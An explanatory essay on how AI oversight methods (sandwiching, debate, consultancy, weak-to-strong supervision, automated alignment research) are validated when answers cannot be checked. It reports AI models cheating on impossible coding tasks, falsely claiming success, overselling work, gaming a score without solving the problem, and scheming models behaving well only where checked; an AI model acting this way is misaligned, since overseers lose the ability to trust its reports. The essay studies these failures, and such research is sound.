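# Validating AI oversight where answers cannot be checked

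## What it means to validate oversight, and the ways ground truth can be missing

AI oversight means judging what an AI system produces or does in order to train, correct or approve it. A person who rates a chatbot's answers is doing oversight, and so is a program that reads an agent's planned actions and blocks some of them. Validating an oversight method means gathering evidence that its verdicts are accurate. This is routine when somebody can check the answers, as with arithmetic or much computer code. But a good deal of the work that the safety of advanced AI depends on has no answers to check against.

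Suppose an AI company asks an AI agent to find out whether its next model is safe to release. The agent runs several hundred tests, reads the transcripts and writes a long report concluding that the new model is very unlikely to be scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. A senior researcher spends a week on the report, sends back questions, gets sensible replies and approves it. The company releases the model. Nobody can look up whether the researcher was right. A year without incident wouldn't settle the question, because we would expect that from a safe model and also from a scheming model that has not yet had a good opportunity to act.

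Parts of this case already exist. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* describes how the company sent a draft assessment of the risk from its own models to an internal stress-testing team and to METR, an independent evaluator, and edited the text after their reviews. People still direct the research at Anthropic, but METR found signs in late 2026 that "fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon", according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). The reviewer also has reason to be wary, because Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research writes in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) that AI systems oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they clearly have not, mostly on larger tasks and on tasks that a program cannot easily check.

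### What an error rate needs

Ground truth is the correct answer to a question, which the experimenter knows independently of the judgement under test. A task is checkable if the experimenter has such an answer, or an accepted test of success. The usual way to validate a judge (the person or model that gives the verdict in an oversight method) is to collect cases with known answers and count the judge's mistakes.

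A little algebra shows why the known answers are hard to do without. Let *g* be the share of reports that are in fact sound, *s* the chance that the reviewer approves a sound report, and *f* the chance that she approves an unsound one. The share of all reports that she approves is then

*a* = *g*·*s* + (1 − *g*)·*f*

Without labels, an onlooker sees only the approval rate *a*. An *a* of 90% could come from a perfect reviewer given reports of which 90% are sound (*g* = 0.9, *s* = 1, *f* = 0). It could also come from a reviewer who approves 90% of reports regardless of soundness, when half of them are unsound (*g* = 0.5, *s* = *f* = 0.9). For safety, the most important quantity is *f*, the share of unsound reports that the reviewer approves, and only unsound reports can be used to estimate it. Even if a reviewer catches all 30 reports that the experimenter knows to be unsound, *f* could still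 be almost 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

The estimate is also specific to the source of the cases. A reviewer who does well on reports by human colleagues may do worse on reports by an AI agent. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, argues that training on human approval rewards work that looks right to human judges, so the errors that remain tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch.

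*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific research, treats a person in the loop as one more verification stage, whose reliability someone has to establish. It notes that projects often cite a "human in the loop" as a safeguard without specifying what the person verifies, what information they see or how anyone tracks their accuracy.

Experimenters can sometimes design a test so that they know the truth in advance. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks, on which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Any claim to have completed these tasks had to be false, so nobody needed to judge the reports on their merits. The safety report in the opening case can't be checked this way.

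### Scalable oversight

In a 2023 talk, Jan Leike, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, gave the standard reason for wanting something better than unaided review. As AI progresses, it can take on harder tasks, but the difficulty of the tasks that people can reliably evaluate stays about the same. Scalable oversight refers to methods, usually with AI help, that let an overseer judge work she could not judge well alone.

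In AI critique, a model points out possible flaws and the overseer decides whether they are real. This is meant to work because evaluation is easier than generation. For example, confirming a bug that someone has pointed out takes less skill than finding it. In debate, two AI systems argue opposing sides before a judge, who may be able to settle the dispute by examining the one step that decides it. Decomposition splits a hard judgement into smaller ones that people, or models they already trust, can make, and then combines the results. Weak-to-strong supervision trains a stronger model on a weaker model's labels to simulate people supervising an AI system more capable than they are.

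It is unclear whether these methods would work for alignment research. Leike (2023), in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, argued that such research is easier to evaluate than to produce, because otherwise people with good ideas could not convince colleagues who had not had the same ideas, and the field would be stuck anyway. This argument seems right for ideas that people come up with and explain in good faith. It is weaker for an AI system that training has pushed towards proposals that look good, an objection Leike raised and left open. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), doubts that even a giant team of ordinary crowd workers could evaluate a new piece of string theory, however finely the task was divided and however many AI debates they listened to. But he wants these methods for judging work at the level of top human experts, which he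 says should be much easier than judging superhuman work.

For experiments that validate oversight, Leike wanted test tasks that come from the real world, are too hard for people to judge unaided, and have a ground truth. These properties rarely go together, because when people can't evaluate a real task, usually nobody knows the answer.

### Four ways for the truth to be missing

"No ground truth" covers several different situations, and they call for different remedies.

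| What stands in the way | What would supply the answer | Example from alignment research |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | More experts, money or computing power | Would a different way of pre-training have produced a model that does not scheme? |
| Time | Waiting | Will a research agenda that looks promising today lead to a method that works? |
| Danger | A trial that could itself be catastrophic | Will a model far more capable than people behave well once it has the means to do serious harm? |
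| No accepted method | Nothing that all sides would accept | Does a formal definition of "agent" capture what researchers mean by the word? |

Cost is the easiest of these obstacles to deal with, since an experimenter can pay for answers on just a sample of cases. In the extreme case, though, there is no expert to pay. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), says that overseeing systems smarter than their overseers is hard because "you have no way of obtaining ground truth". He says such a system may do things too complex for people to understand, with flaws too subtle for them to catch. In November 2025 he thought that AI had not yet reached that point, and that people could still understand what models did by reading the transcripts.

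Sometimes ground truth is missing because the overseer has to decide before the answer becomes available. Forecasts are a clear example, as are many decisions about which research to fund.

The term "unsafe to verify" comes from Charlie Griffin of the UK AI Security Institute, in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026). In principle, people could find out whether a superintelligent system is aligned by releasing it and watching, but if it is misaligned, they would find out too late. The alternatives are safer but less direct, like testing a drug in a petri dish instead of on a patient. Griffin contrasts this with work on making AI more capable, where a bad research idea eventually fails to improve a benchmark score and does little harm.

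The last row differs in kind from the others. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) defines a question as conceptual if it has no realistically accessible ground truth and no widely accepted method of resolving it, but people can still make progress on it by considering arguments. Its examples include free will and whether GPT-5 is conscious. The paper also notes that a single topic can include both conceptual and non-conceptual questions. For example, a proof can settle whether a set of axioms for voting is consistent, but it is a conceptual question whether those axioms express what people mean by a fair vote.

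The safety report from the opening case also mixes them. Whether the new model is scheming is a matter of fact, but the most direct test is dangerous. The report also depends on a judgement about how much an experiment on a small, deliberately misaligned model reveals about a large one. More computing power would help with that judgement, but researchers have no agreed rule for when the evidence is enough.

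### Crisp tasks, fuzzy tasks and flawed judges

Another way to sort tasks is by how clear the standard of success is. Leike proposed in 2024 that research tasks range from crisp to fuzzy. In Bowkis and colleagues' version, a crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has clear evaluation criteria, meaning that one can verify success and experts reliably agree on the correct answer. A fuzzy task, such as deciding what a research paper implies, lacks clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about whether an output is good.

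Fuzzy tasks can still be overseen. Nobody can write down exactly what makes a picture a picture of a bus, but people recognise buses easily, and their judgements make good training labels. The same is true of much ordinary writing. Bowkis and colleagues therefore define a narrower class, hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

The word "systematically" is important here. If nine reviewers each judge correctly 70% of the time and err independently, a majority vote among them is right about 90% of the time. If all nine share a blind spot, the vote will be wrong in the same way, and adding a tenth reviewer who shares it won't help. The paper's historical example is the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed light waves travel through. The mistake was revealed by the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and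 then Einstein's special relativity in 1905, not by consensus among experts.

Physics recovered because physicists had time to find and correct their mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers may not have that time, since a mistaken assessment could lead a company to deploy a misaligned system before anyone finds the error. They are mainly concerned with the "overall safety assessment", a calibrated estimate, based on all the evidence, of the probability that the next AI system is not scheming. Producing one involves hard-to-supervise judgements about how far results on proxy measures carry over to the property of interest, and about how to combine results with correlated errors.

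They argue from the history of science and by analogy that these judgements are systematically flawed, not merely difficult. This evidence is suggestive, but nobody has measured the size of the flaw in alignment research itself, and doing so would require the missing ground truth. It seems clear that fuzzy judgements also occur within work that looks crisp. For example, an agent that automatically searches a model for bad behaviour produces a count of incidents, but a person or model must first choose which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment and how to read an ambiguous transcript.

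### Judging the output and judging the process

An overseer who cannot judge a piece of work directly may still know something about where it came from. Carlsmith distinguishes output-focused evaluation, which examines the work itself, from process-focused evaluation, which examines whatever produced it. A reader can assess a string theory textbook by trying to follow the physics, or by checking the authors' reputations and the peer review. Most real judgements mix the two. A detective believes Bob's alibi partly because the story is detailed and consistent, and partly because Bob probably couldn't have invented it. If Bob were a superintelligence, the same story would be much weaker evidence. Similarly, a manager's code review may be good enough to catch accidental bugs but useless against bugs the programmer hid on purpose, so the manager also needs some reason to trust the programmer.

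Scientists already review each other's work, but this may offer only limited reassurance about overseeing AI agents. Reviewers usually have good evidence that a human colleague is trying to do honest research. They may have less evidence of this for an AI agent, in which case they have to rely more on examining its output.

For AI systems, Carlsmith treats process-focused evaluation as predicting generalisation, meaning how a system that behaves well on tasks people can judge will behave on tasks they cannot. For example, if people can grade physics problems of difficulty 1 and 2 but not 3, they can train a model on level 1, test it on level 2, and take the result as evidence about level 3. He includes research on weak-to-strong generalisation in this category. Another source of evidence is transparency, the study of a model's internal workings and stated reasoning, which would ideally reveal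 whether the model is trying to do what its overseers want.

Neither route removes the need for validation. The physics example gives a measured result for the step from level 1 to level 2, which supports a conclusion about level 3 only if the next step is similar enough. Carlsmith acknowledges that a scheming model could also behave well at exactly the levels where people can check. The opening case involves a circularity, because in the research programme that Bowkis and colleagues sketch, each generation of agents helps produce the evidence that the next is not scheming. The reviewer's trust in the agent that wrote the report therefore rests partly on an earlier report, which an earlier reviewer approved without being able to look up the answer either.

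### How much of the field has this problem

Leike (2026), in *Alignment is not solved*, calls automated alignment research a hard fuzzy task. He reports that his team at Anthropic made little progress on such tasks in 2025, even though its scalable oversight research focused on them for much of the year. Carlsmith thinks people can evaluate at least some alignment research done by AI, and he sorts research by how people evaluate it.

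In what Carlsmith calls "number-go-up" domains, the main question is whether a clear metric improved. Some alignment work is like this, such as reducing how often a model cheats on its tests. In normal science, people ask whether an experiment was well designed, whether a hypothesis fits the data and what it predicts next. These questions are fuzzier, but experiments and formal methods constrain the answers, and humans have a fairly strong record of judging such work. Carlsmith also includes mathematics in this category. Conceptual research relies mainly on thinking and arguing, and no result confirms who was right. His standard examples are philosophy and futurism, where he considers the human record much weaker and disagreements persist for a very long time.

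This classification depends on how work can be evaluated, not on how deep its ideas are. Relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it made predictions that physicists could test, so it falls under normal science. Work on a topic can also change category. Deceptive alignment could once be studied only by argument, but researchers can now run experiments on parts of it. Carlsmith's category of conceptual research is also broader than Cooper and colleagues' category of conceptual questions, because it includes forecasts whose answers will arrive too late for the person who must judge them now.

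Carlsmith thinks a lot of alignment research is ordinary empirical science. For example, researchers fine-tune a model on insecure code and observe how its other behaviour changes, or test whether auditors can find an objective deliberately hidden in a model. He considers the field unusually well placed because its experiments run at computer speed and give access to a model's internals as well as its behaviour. He expects that people can evaluate such work about as well as they evaluate biology, and hopes that AI systems can then do a great deal of it, including experiments on how to oversee the remaining, conceptual research.

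The disagreement with Bowkis and colleagues is narrower than it first looks, since both sides accept that experiments need interpretation. Carlsmith replies that competing interpretations usually make further predictions that one can test. This is true of claims about the models in the experiment, but less so of claims about a more capable model in a situation that nobody can safely set up. He concedes that safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe to deploy) are at least partly conceptual, because someone has to combine diverse evidence into one assessment of risk. Leike offers some reassurance from practice, reporting that decisions that depend on research taste take up only a very small fraction of his team's time. But the share of time is a poor measure of how much depends on those decisions. In the opening case, the agent may have spent nearly all of its effort on experiments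 that a competent colleague could check, but the reviewer's approval still depended on the few pages that argued from those experiments that the model was safe.

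## Experiments on proxy tasks with known answers

Nobody can score the reviewer in the opening case, so researchers who study oversight methods mostly use proxy tasks, which stand in for the task that matters. They score a judge on a question whose answer the experimenters know but the judge does not.

### Sandwiching

Ajeya Cotra, an AI safety researcher, proposed the standard design for such experiments in 2021. It is called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of the non-experts and that of the experts in the experiment. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman, Hyun and colleagues worked out the idea in detail and ran the first sandwiching experiment.

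Researchers choose a task that the model can do better than a typical person but worse than an expert. Non-experts then try to get reliable answers out of the model. They may question it, compare its answers, retrain it or make two copies debate, but they may not consult an expert or anything an expert has written. Experts examine the results only after the non-experts are satisfied with them, and compare them with what the model does under the experts' own careful supervision. If the non-experts did badly, the researchers revise the oversight method and start again.

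Cotra's example was medical advice. A large language model has been trained on more medical research than any clinician has read, along with much outdated research and many uninformed posts. Non-clinicians would try to make it give only sound advice, and clinicians would grade the outcome. The eventual aim is a method that non-experts can apply correctly on the first attempt, since no expert will be able to correct them once models are better than every expert.

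Bowman and colleagues simplified this design by letting participants only chat with the model, not retrain it, and by replacing the experts with an answer key. One group answered multiple-choice exam questions from a collection called MMLU, many of which need specialist knowledge. The other group answered questions from QuALITY, a reading test based on stories of about 5,000 words. They had five minutes per question, which was too little time to read the story.

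On the exam questions, participants got 57% right on their own and 75% with the model's help, while the model alone got 66% at best. On the stories, they got 49% on their own and 77% with help, while the model alone got 67%. Published estimates for experts are 90% on the exam questions and about 94% on the stories. The non-experts therefore scored higher with the model's help than they or the model did alone, but well below the experts.

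The experiment was small, with five participants per task and 100 questions per condition. The researchers dropped one participant from each group for doing too well unaided (84% on the exams and 89% on the stories). This was reasonable, because those people were not really non-experts, but it removed the participants whom the model was least likely to help. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which is a more serious departure from the design because an overseer in the opening case gets no such feedback. The participants could use the answers to learn which ways of questioning the model worked.

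Participants' confidence rose along with their accuracy, and on the exams confidence rose faster, from 54% to 80%. Across all participants, 81% of the exam answers given with the maximum confidence of 99% were correct. Some participants accepted plausible but false claims from the model. Overconfidence matters because sandwiching requires the non-experts to decide for themselves when the answers are good enough.

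### Debate about a text the judge cannot see

To test debate, experimenters need debaters who know more than the judge, and the easiest way to arrange this is to hide information from the judge. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used hard QuALITY questions about science-fiction stories, and each question had one right and one wrong answer. The two debaters had read the story and the judge had not. They argued in writing for opposite answers and could reveal short passages, which the software marked as genuine quotations. The judge could ask questions and end the session whenever she chose. She could not rely on general knowledge because the stories were fiction. In 91% of debates, the judge initially put the probability that a given answer was right between 45% and 55%.

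The comparison was with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single consultant. The experimenters assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time, to represent the worst case of training on human approval, in which raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that ordinary use of AI has the same structure as consultancy, since a person often has to decide whether to accept one model's answer.

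Judges were right 84% of the time with human debaters, compared with 74% under consultancy. Most of the debaters came from New York University's debate team. When GPT-4 replaced them, the difference disappeared. GPT-4 quoted much less evidence than people did and often repeated its quotations.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) improved the results of AI debaters by having the model write 16 versions of each argument and keeping the most persuasive. They tested human and AI judges, and also measured how well judges did without help.

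| Experiment | Unaided | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters, human judges | not measured (chance is 50%) | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 debaters, human judges | not measured (chance is 50%) | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues, AI debaters, AI judges | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Khan and colleagues, AI debaters, human judges | 60% | 78% | 88% |

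Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the models were, which they could measure without an answer key by counting how often a judge sided with each one. AI judges became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when consultants were. This is probably the most encouraging result for debate as a training method, because training would reward models for persuading the judge. But the researchers only selected among drafts and did not train the debaters to win.

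The judges in these experiments had no opinion to start with. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports an experiment in which judges who already held mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 assessed factual claims about the disease. Debate raised their accuracy from 63% to 70%, while consultancy lowered it from 61% to 60%.

Much of this may depend on the hidden text. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified quotations, a debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer is right. Their data also suggest that the quotations accounted for much of the judges' accuracy, since judges who saw only the quotations did better than judges who saw both quotations and arguments. Finding the relevant passage in a document helps the reviewer of a safety report, but she may have every page in front of her and still be unable to tell whether the argument is sound.

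### Debate when the judge can see everything

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested this harder case in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, using nine tasks with 128 questions each. Three tasks had a text hidden from the judge, as before. In the other six, which covered mathematics, logic, science, general knowledge and questions with images, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges were AI models, most of them weaker, so on these six tasks the debaters' advantage over most judges was in ability.

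Debate beat consultancy across the tasks, but it did much less well when compared with an unaided judge. On tasks with a text hidden from the judge, debate helped all but the weakest judge, though showing the judge the text helped more. On text-only tasks with nothing hidden, debate gave the GPT-3.5 judge a small gain and made no statistically significant difference to the Gemini Pro 1.0 judge. The weakest judge and the judge that was the same model as the debaters both did worse with debate.

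The researchers read 12 debates on logic problems in which their strongest judge had reached the wrong verdict. In 11 of them, the judge had made a logical error, often even after the honest debater had correctly pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument.

Kenton and colleagues also note that consultancy is an easy baseline to beat, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. The figures from Michael and colleagues show how much this matters. Their judges were right about 60% of the time when a human consultant argued for the wrong answer, which implies about 88% when he argued for the right one. Suppose that the consultant had been right in 86% of cases instead of 50%, and that the judges had treated him no differently. Their accuracy would then have been

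0.86 × 88% + 0.14 × 60% ≈ 84%

which is the same as under debate.

In a variant called open consultancy, the consultant chooses which answer to defend. On the hidden-text tasks, the model chose correctly 88% of the time, and judges were more accurate than in the equivalent form of debate. But they were about as likely to believe the consultant when it was wrong as when it was right. Under debate, judges rejected wrong choices much more often, though they also accepted right ones somewhat less often. An overseer who cares mainly about *f*, the share of unsound work that she approves, could therefore prefer debate even where it makes her less accurate overall.

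### Debate as a source of rewards

In reinforcement learning, a judge's verdicts can serve as rewards, so approving a wrong answer teaches the model to produce more like it. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested whether debate makes these verdicts more accurate. One model, the proposer, solved a programming problem or an abstract visual puzzle. A second copy, the critic, agreed or disagreed with the solution and gave reasons. A weaker model, the judge, saw the problem, the solution and the arguments, and ruled the solution correct or incorrect. Under consultancy, the only argument the judge saw was the proposer's defense of its own solution. Neither model had to argue for an answer it considered false, and the experiment withheld only the tests and target solutions used to determine whether a solution was correct.

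Plain accuracy would be a misleading score here. If 75% of solutions are correct, a judge who approves everything is 75% accurate but useless. The researchers instead used macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for the verdicts "correct" and "incorrect". The F1 score for a verdict combines how often the judge is right when she gives it with the share of cases deserving it that she finds. The judge who approves everything gets 0.86 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", so her macro-F1 is 0.43.

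The experiment covered five pairs of models. For three of them, including Claude Opus 4.6 overseen by Opus 4.5, debate raised macro-F1 by 7 to 16 percentage points compared with consultancy, depending on the pair and the prompt. The judge's rate of approving wrong solutions (*f*) fell by 7 to 10 points. For the other two pairs, debate had no measurable effect.

Elasky and colleagues trace the split to two conditions. First, the critic must be better at spotting wrong solutions than the judge is when shown only the solution. Second, the judge must check the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. In one of the unsuccessful pairs, the judge did its own checking in 82% of its correct verdicts under consultancy, but in only 31% with a critic present. Both conditions held in all three successful pairs and failed in the other two. Five pairs are too few to show which condition matters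 more, or whether both just reflect the models' general ability.

These results conflict with the earlier ones in two places. Kenton and colleagues found little or no benefit over an unaided judge when nothing was hidden, while the three successful pairs show a clear benefit. They also found that debate beat consultancy across all their tasks, while two of the newer pairs show no advantage for debate. A plausible explanation for the second conflict is that the newer study did not handicap consultancy by forcing the consultant to defend wrong answers. The first is harder to explain because the models, tasks and form of debate all differ.

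Khan and colleagues, Kenton and colleagues, and Elasky and colleagues all found that further rounds of argument made no real difference. In the newest study, a single opening statement from the critic produced almost the whole gain, so the judge was helped by an independent critique, which is a simpler method than debate. Further rounds may still become valuable once models have been trained to argue well, and the theorems about debate concern debaters that already do.

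### Letting the advisers change their minds

Debaters must defend their answer to the end, even if the other side convinces them. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes an alternative in which two AI consultants try to find the truth together. In each round, they identify the crux of their disagreement, such as a premise or a step of reasoning that only one of them accepts. Each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree or after five rounds, and the judge then gives her verdict.

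The test used 620 multiple-choice questions at graduate level or above, with weak AI models as judges. The researchers kept only questions on which the two consultants initially disagreed and one was right. On average, the judges scored 19.6% unaided, 49.2% after a debate, 57.0% after "double consultancy" (in which each consultant argues for its own answer without seeing what the other has written) and 62.1% after disagreement resolution.

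One of the two answers was always right, so choosing between them at random would have scored 50%. Debate did no better than that on average, so its large apparent gain over the unaided judge could come entirely from narrowing the options to two. Double consultancy's good results need not contradict the earlier finding that debate beats consultancy, because double consultancy lets the judge hear both sides and ordinary consultancy does not. It resembles a debate without replies, so its results fit the evidence that replies add little.

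The judge contributed almost nothing to the success of disagreement resolution. The consultants reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and the judge accepted the agreed answer 605 times out of 607, so the score mostly measures how often two strong models come to agree on the right answer. Taking the first answer of whichever consultant was stronger on each set of questions would have scored 64.6%.

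Jiang and colleagues assume that the consultants are honest, and they warn that consultants can agree on a wrong answer. The method may be a good way to get better answers from honest models, but a judge who approves whatever the consultants agree on provides almost no check on models that might be scheming. The method's advantage over debate disappeared with stronger judges, who could make more use of the arguments.

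### Performance gap recovered

The experiments so far score the judge. Research on weak-to-strong supervision scores the model that learns from her. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced both the experimental design and its usual measure. They trained a small model on correct labels, to play the part of the human supervisor. They then trained a large model, the student, on the small model's labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they also trained a copy of the large model on the correct labels. The performance gap recovered, or PGR, is

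PGR = (student trained on weak labels − weak supervisor) / (student trained on true labels − weak supervisor)

Suppose the weak supervisor scores 60%, the student trained on its labels scores 72%, and a student trained on true labels scores 80%. PGR is then (72 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.6, so the student trained on weak labels has closed 60% of the gap between its supervisor and the student trained on true labels. PGR is 0 when the student only matches its supervisor and 1 when it matches the student trained on true labels.

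When a model at about the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on standard language tasks, PGR was typically about 0.5. It rose to nearly 0.8 when the training also rewarded GPT-4 for being confident in its own answers. Results were much worse for predicting which chatbot responses people prefer, the task closest to how companies train chatbots.

Burns and colleagues give two reasons why the real problem may be harder. A future model will probably be good at predicting human judgements, so it could learn to reproduce its supervisors' mistakes, whereas GPT-4 had probably not learned to predict a small model's mistakes. GPT-4's original training data also included many human-level answers to similar questions, so it already had the ability to be drawn out. Future models' training data will not include superhuman answers in the same way.

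PGR is convenient because it reduces success to a single number, which AI agents doing alignment research can also be set to optimise. It becomes unreliable when the gap between the supervisor and the student trained on true labels is small. If they score 78% and 80%, an error of one percentage point in measuring the student trained by the supervisor changes PGR by 0.5. Calculating PGR also requires known answers, both to train the student that learns from true labels and to score all three models.

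### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

A judge can reject a flawed proof because it is long or because she misread a sound step, and her verdict will still match the answer key. With only two possible verdicts, this will happen often, and a method that relies on judges being right for the wrong reasons may fail as soon as the flaws appear in a different kind of work.

In Michael and colleagues' experiment, judges were more accurate when GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer (87%) than when it argued for the right one (74%). The researchers think this is probably because GPT-4 lied clumsily, and catching it in a lie revealed which side it had been given. This clue would help much less against a model that lies well. Human debaters could also reveal their side, because they often took longer to write when defending the wrong answer. The researchers had anticipated this and showed the judge both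 sides' speeches at the same time, so that she could not use the delay as a clue.

To test for this directly, experimenters need to know whether a solution contains an error and where it is. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *FindTheFlaws*, built five datasets. Four cover medicine, mathematics, science and programming, and the fifth mixes law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. Each contains long worked solutions that experts have either confirmed as correct or marked with the specific error. A judge gets one score for saying whether a solution is flawed and, on most tasks, another for identifying the same error as the expert.

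One part of the programming dataset consists of arguments that correctly classify a program as right or wrong but misidentify what is wrong with it. A judge who looked only at the conclusion would accept them all. To pass, she has to explain why the argument fails.

Annotated errors would also help explain why a debate goes badly on hard questions. The judge may be failing to follow honest arguments, or the debaters may be winning with false ones. Both lower the judge's accuracy, but the second is worse because training on her verdicts would then reward dishonesty. However, experts have to find and annotate the errors first, which is slow and expensive. In these datasets, an AI model also decides whether the judge's description of an error matches the expert's, so the score depends on another judgement that could be wrong.

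### Tasks that are hard for novices and easy for specialists

Questions that novices find hard and specialists find easy can provide both a judge who lacks the relevant expertise and a reliable answer key. A novice can read every word of a surgical case and still be unable to say whether the treatment was right. This is closer to the reviewer's problem than hiding a story from the judge. Experimenters do have to confirm that this gap in expertise exists, which is clear from the two participants Bowman and colleagues excluded.

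The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has called for more tasks of this type. In *Benchmark Design and Evaluation*, part of its research agenda, AISI asks for tests in areas where expertise, cost or time limits what people can evaluate, and suggests hiding some of an agent's actions from the judge as a stand-in for human limitations. More ambitiously, it asks for a benchmark for research advice on which scores do not simply rise as models become generally more capable. Otherwise, a higher score might reflect only a better model rather than better oversight.

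Elsewhere in the agenda, AISI recommends small trials to improve the design of studies with human judges. Earlier human studies at OpenAI found weaknesses in debate itself. Dishonest debaters could win by using ambiguous language or by making long arguments whose flaws were hard to find.

A successful sandwiching experiment shows that a method can help a judge who lacks a text, knowledge or a skill that an expert has. This is useful to know because many overseers will be in that position. The experiment does not test whether the method also helps when no expert has what the judge lacks.

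The choice of questions makes this gap wider than it may seem. Khan and colleagues used only questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered the same way and called unambiguous. Kenton and colleagues left out exam questions on business ethics because they lacked clearly right and wrong answers. These choices are sensible when an experiment needs an answer key, but they remove the fuzzy questions. Some remained in a test of common misconceptions that Kenton and colleagues used. Of the 12 mistaken verdicts they examined on that test, six involved an ambiguous question that the dishonest debater had interpreted to suit its side.

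The answer key also would not reveal a mistake that the experts share, such as the belief that the aether exists. If a sandwiching experiment in 1880 had tested students on that question, with leading physicists as the experts, a method would have received full marks for leading students to conclude that the aether exists, and would have failed if it led them to doubt it.

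## Alignment research scored by a metric

Sandwiching experiments test whether a judge can recognise good work. Some alignment research may not need such a judge, because anyone can run a proposed method and measure the result. Wen, Qiu and colleagues call such research "outcome-gradable" in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. If researchers can frame enough alignment problems this way, AI agents could do much of the field's work, with a score in place of a reviewer. Two Anthropic studies, published in April and August 2026, test how far this works.

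### Nine agents and one score

In the April study, Wen and colleagues asked AI agents to find better methods of weak-to-strong supervision. The weaker model had 0.5 billion parameters and the stronger one 4 billion. The models' main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. The agents were scored on PGR, the share of the performance gap that a method recovers.

Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel. Each had its own workspace, and they shared a forum for findings, a code store and a server that returned a PGR score for the predictions they submitted. The researchers prescribed no workflow, but they gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data. After five days, which included 800 cumulative hours of work and cost about $18,000, the best method reached a PGR of 0.97.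 Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached 0.23.

These figures come from rather different tasks. The two people adapted known methods, while the agents could invent new ones and had about seven times as many working hours (if the researchers kept to eight-hour days). People also helped the agents by choosing their starting points. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), which summarises the study, agents without these starting points quickly settled on similar ideas and reached almost three times the human score, or a PGR of somewhat under 0.7.

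For each task, the researchers held back two test sets, one from the same sources as the training data and one from different or harder material. The second was meant to check that a method had not just picked up the quirks of one dataset. They removed all the labels from the agents' workspaces and kept them on the scoring server. But they put no limit on submissions, so the agents could use their test scores to choose between methods. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this turned the test set into a validation set, and 0.97 is probably higher than the same method would score on fresh questions.

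A more basic reason not to rely on the 0.97 is that the search for the winning method used true labels constantly, because calculating PGR requires them, even though the method itself uses none. People supervising a system more capable than themselves would have no such score to guide a search. They would have to take a method that had worked on checkable tasks and apply it where they could not check how well it worked. The most relevant evidence for that situation is what happened when the researchers moved finished methods to new tasks.

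Wen and colleagues applied two ideas from the chat task to judging whether solutions to mathematics and coding problems were correct, adjusting settings but not changing the methods. The first idea, which had scored 0.97 on the chat task, scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, where it still doubled the human baseline. The second scored 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on coding. They explain that the second idea relied heavily on the strong model's guesses before any training, and those guesses were much poorer for code. The explanation is sensible, but they could give it only because they had the coding scores. A supervisor without answers would need to know beforehand which ideas would fail on her task.

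Wen and colleagues also tried one idea on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and data about which chat replies people find helpful. The method estimates how likely each weak label is to be wrong and corrects it using the strong model's own preferences. It raised the score on a held-out evaluation by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The researchers suspect that they failed to draw out what the model knew. They had asked it to choose between replies A and B without reasoning first, and the resulting preferences were too weak to correct the labels usefully. They add that the agents' ideas tend to exploit structure specific to the data and models the agents worked with.

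A single trial like this can't distinguish a useless method from one with a small benefit. The trial also may not have tested the agents' best work. Anthropic's summary calls the method the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues list it with a PGR of 0.78 on the chat task.

Agents in the April study sometimes raised the score without solving the problem. Ordinary out-of-distribution tests, which use data from a different source, did not always reveal this. Anthropic disqualified such entries when it detected them. Wen and colleagues recommend that agents work across several domains from the start and that researchers then test the results on entirely new datasets.

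### Ten alignment failures

In the August study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten faults in how models behave, including deception, sycophancy (caving to a user's stated belief), privacy violations, power seeking and compliance with harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safety training.

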